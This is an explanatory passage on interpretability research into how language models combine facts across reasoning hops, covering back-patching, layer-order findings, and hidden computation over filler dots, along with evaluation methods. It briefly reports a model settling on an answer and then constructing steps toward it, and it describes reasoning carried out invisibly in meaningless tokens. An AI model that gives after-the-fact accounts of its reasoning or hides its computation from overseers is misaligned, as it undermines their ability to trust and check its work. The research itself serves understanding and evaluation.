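In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used Patchscopes to study why models fail to combine facts they know, which is the kind of failure the compositionality gap measures. They tested six open models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. One prompt was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which requires the model to go through John Lennon to reach Yoko Ono.

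When the models answered correctly, the bridge entity was readable at the end of the song's title in 46% to 75% of cases. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 8 on average, and the final answer appeared around layer 17, at the last token of the prompt. Tests that included blocking attention between these two positions suggested that information usually passed from the end of the title to the last token in the middle layers.

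The bridge entity was also readable in 41% to 78% of the failures. Biran and colleagues suggested that the model had sometimes found Lennon too late, when the remaining layers no longer held the fact about his wife. To test this, they copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue from there, so that it could use the early layers again. This "back-patching" produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token.

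This count is generous because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked. An 80-layer model has 3,160 such pairs, and some may have produced the right answer by luck. The bridge entity appeared later in failures than in successes for four of the six models, but slightly earlier for LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

Zhang and colleagues found more direct evidence that a second pass can help. They redesigned their small model to send its activations through the same layers twice, and it could then answer the new two-step questions that the ordinary version had always failed. Both versions had the same facts, so the ordinary version's failure had come from how it could use them.

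### Do models take the hops in order?

These results suggest that a model finds the bridge entity in its early layers and uses it in later ones. According to the survey by Pan and colleagues, most studies support this picture, and the number of layers limits how many hops a model can make. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) found an unusually clear sequence of steps in a small transformer that had learned to find paths through a tree. The model worked backwards from the goal, climbing one level of the tree per layer, so a model can work step by step in a different order than a person would.

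Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute that this pattern holds for longer questions. They used Patchscopes on GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, with two- to four-hop questions that the models had answered correctly and whose sub-questions they had also all answered correctly. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared before the answer, as earlier studies had found. But on four-hop questions, Llama's final answer was readable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity wasn't readable until layer 5.6 at its usual place, the end of the starting entity's name. If the model had worked out each hop from the one before, the answer should have appeared last.

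Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, including possible answers, and that attention in the later layers picks out the relevant ones. If a question ends by asking for a capital, for example, that wording could lead the model to recall some capitals before it has identified the country. They compare this early recall to intuition.

The evidence is mixed. In GPT-J's four-hop questions, the answer appeared later on average than all three bridge entities, though there were only 42 such questions. Liu and colleagues also corrupted activations to test which ones mattered. In GPT-J, corrupting the early layers at the end of the question did more harm than corrupting them at the starting entity. In the stronger Llama model, this did much less harm. So the early answers in Llama were readable but apparently not very important, and any probe can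 likewise find information that a model barely uses.

Some of the early answers may also have come from direct associations. Requiring the model to know each individual fact doesn't exclude such answers, and Liu and colleagues did not apply the kind of filter that Yang, Kassner and colleagues used. Liu's group regards these shortcuts as an extreme case of the same early recall, in which the model uses the recalled answer directly.

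A model may have several ways to reach an answer, and training can change which one it uses. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment in which pretrained models guessed answers that seemed plausible on the surface when the text contained distractors. After fine-tuning, the models retrieved the intermediate entities in order. Models can also work backward from a result. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post about Anthropic's tracing work, describes a mathematics example in which Claude settled on the final number first and then found steps that led to it.

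### Hidden steps across meaningless tokens

A model can also spread its hidden steps over tokens that mean nothing. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed dots, numbers or letters between a question and its answer. This made two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, more accurate. On systems of equations, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%.

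The logit lens revealed the models' intermediate steps before they answered. When DeepSeek had to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number was readable early in the row of dots and the second further along. The sum appeared in the late layers just before the answer. When the model got such a question wrong, the two numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing. Researchers can therefore tell whether a model failed to recall the facts or failed to combine them without asking it any sub-questions.

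To find out whether the models used these values, the researchers transplanted the internal state at the dots from one question, the donor, to another. In one task, the model had to add a given number to a remembered fact, such as the age at which Mozart died. The two questions shared the given number but had different facts. The transplant typically raised the donor's answer from 96th to 11th among the model's possible next tokens, but the model gave that answer in only 13% of cases. Because the given number was the same in both questions, the transplant could have carried either the fact or the finished sum. In a further test with two facts, transplanting only the 12 positions where the first fact was most readable had 93% of the effect of transplanting the whole row, which suggests that the transplant carried the fact.

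Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover hidden values without knowing what to look for. For questions such as what the last letter is in the name of an Indian state's capital, the bridge entity was among the two strongest word candidates in 62% to 67% of cases. When another language model interpreted the 50 strongest candidates, its top two guesses included the bridge entity in 90% to 93% of cases. The models had answered all these questions correctly.

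The interpreting model relied on clues from related words. With the added atomic numbers, its success rate for DeepSeek fell from 82% to 36% when the researchers left only numbers in the list. It barely helped with the equations, which had no such clues, but the hidden value was already among the top two numbers in 82% of those cases for DeepSeek.

The equations used meaningless variable names and random numbers, so the model had no familiar answer to recall. The intermediate values appeared across the layers in the order of the calculation. Perhaps models work more sequentially when they have to, and mix in early guesses when the facts are familiar. If so, the results for *Glass Harbor* should look more like those for the equations than those for Liu and colleagues' questions about real facts. None of these studies compared the two kinds of question in the same model.

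### Cost, access and what an outsider can do

Looking inside a model supports a stronger conclusion than testing its answers, but takes more access and usually more work.

| | Behavioural tests | Probes | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Questions and answers | Activations | Activations, and a way to change them |
| Work for a two-hop question | Three calls for a deletion test | One run, plus training and controls for the probe | From a few runs to several thousand |
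| What a good result supports | The answer depends on the facts and how they combine | The bridge entity is present | The model uses the bridge entity |
| Main reason a result may mislead | An untested shortcut | The probe learned the task, or the model ignores the information | The swap carried something else or did damage |

Searching every layer makes interventions computationally intensive. Biran and colleagues copied the activations from each layer into every layer of the second prompt and generated three continuations each time. For an 80-layer model, that comes to about 19,000 continuations for one token of one question. An evaluator can reduce this number by choosing the layer on a few practice questions and then keeping it fixed, which also prevents chance successes from inflating the result.

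These methods can be used on large models. Liu and colleagues stopped at 8 billion parameters because they lacked computing power, but Brauer and colleagues examined a model with a trillion, using compressed copies for most of the internal analysis. The kind of question limits these methods more than model size does. They all work best when the intermediate step is a single name or number that the evaluator can specify in advance. They also cover fewer situations than behavioural tests, so a successful swap on *Glass Harbor* doesn't show that the model takes both hops in a long news article.

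A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one. The model may store Voss in a form that the probe can't read, spread the information about her over several tokens, or have a second route that takes over when the evaluator disrupts the first. Biran and colleagues consider their figures lower bounds for this reason.

Outsiders can't run any of these tests when only the developer has the weights. The pipeline that Brauer and colleagues built needs the full activations, so nobody outside the companies that develop Claude, Gemini and GPT can test it on those models. In some cases outsiders can still add dots before the answer. A rise in accuracy would suggest hidden computation, but it wouldn't show which steps the model took.

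An outsider can study a similar open model instead. This shows what such models can do and helps find badly designed questions. But GPT-J and Llama responded very differently to the same intervention, so results from an open model are a poor guide to any particular closed one. Otherwise, the outsider can run behavioural tests and limit the conclusion to the combination claim.

The remaining way to test the internal claim is to ask the developer to run the test. The outsider should write the texts and keep them private until the test begins. Both sides should agree beforehand on the layers, the controls and the answer each swap should produce, so that "Tarn" counts as a success and "Carrow" does not. The developer should then return the answers to every item, including those where the swap had no effect. The outsider still has to trust that the developer ran the test as agreed, unless an independent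 auditor can watch it or run it on the developer's machines.
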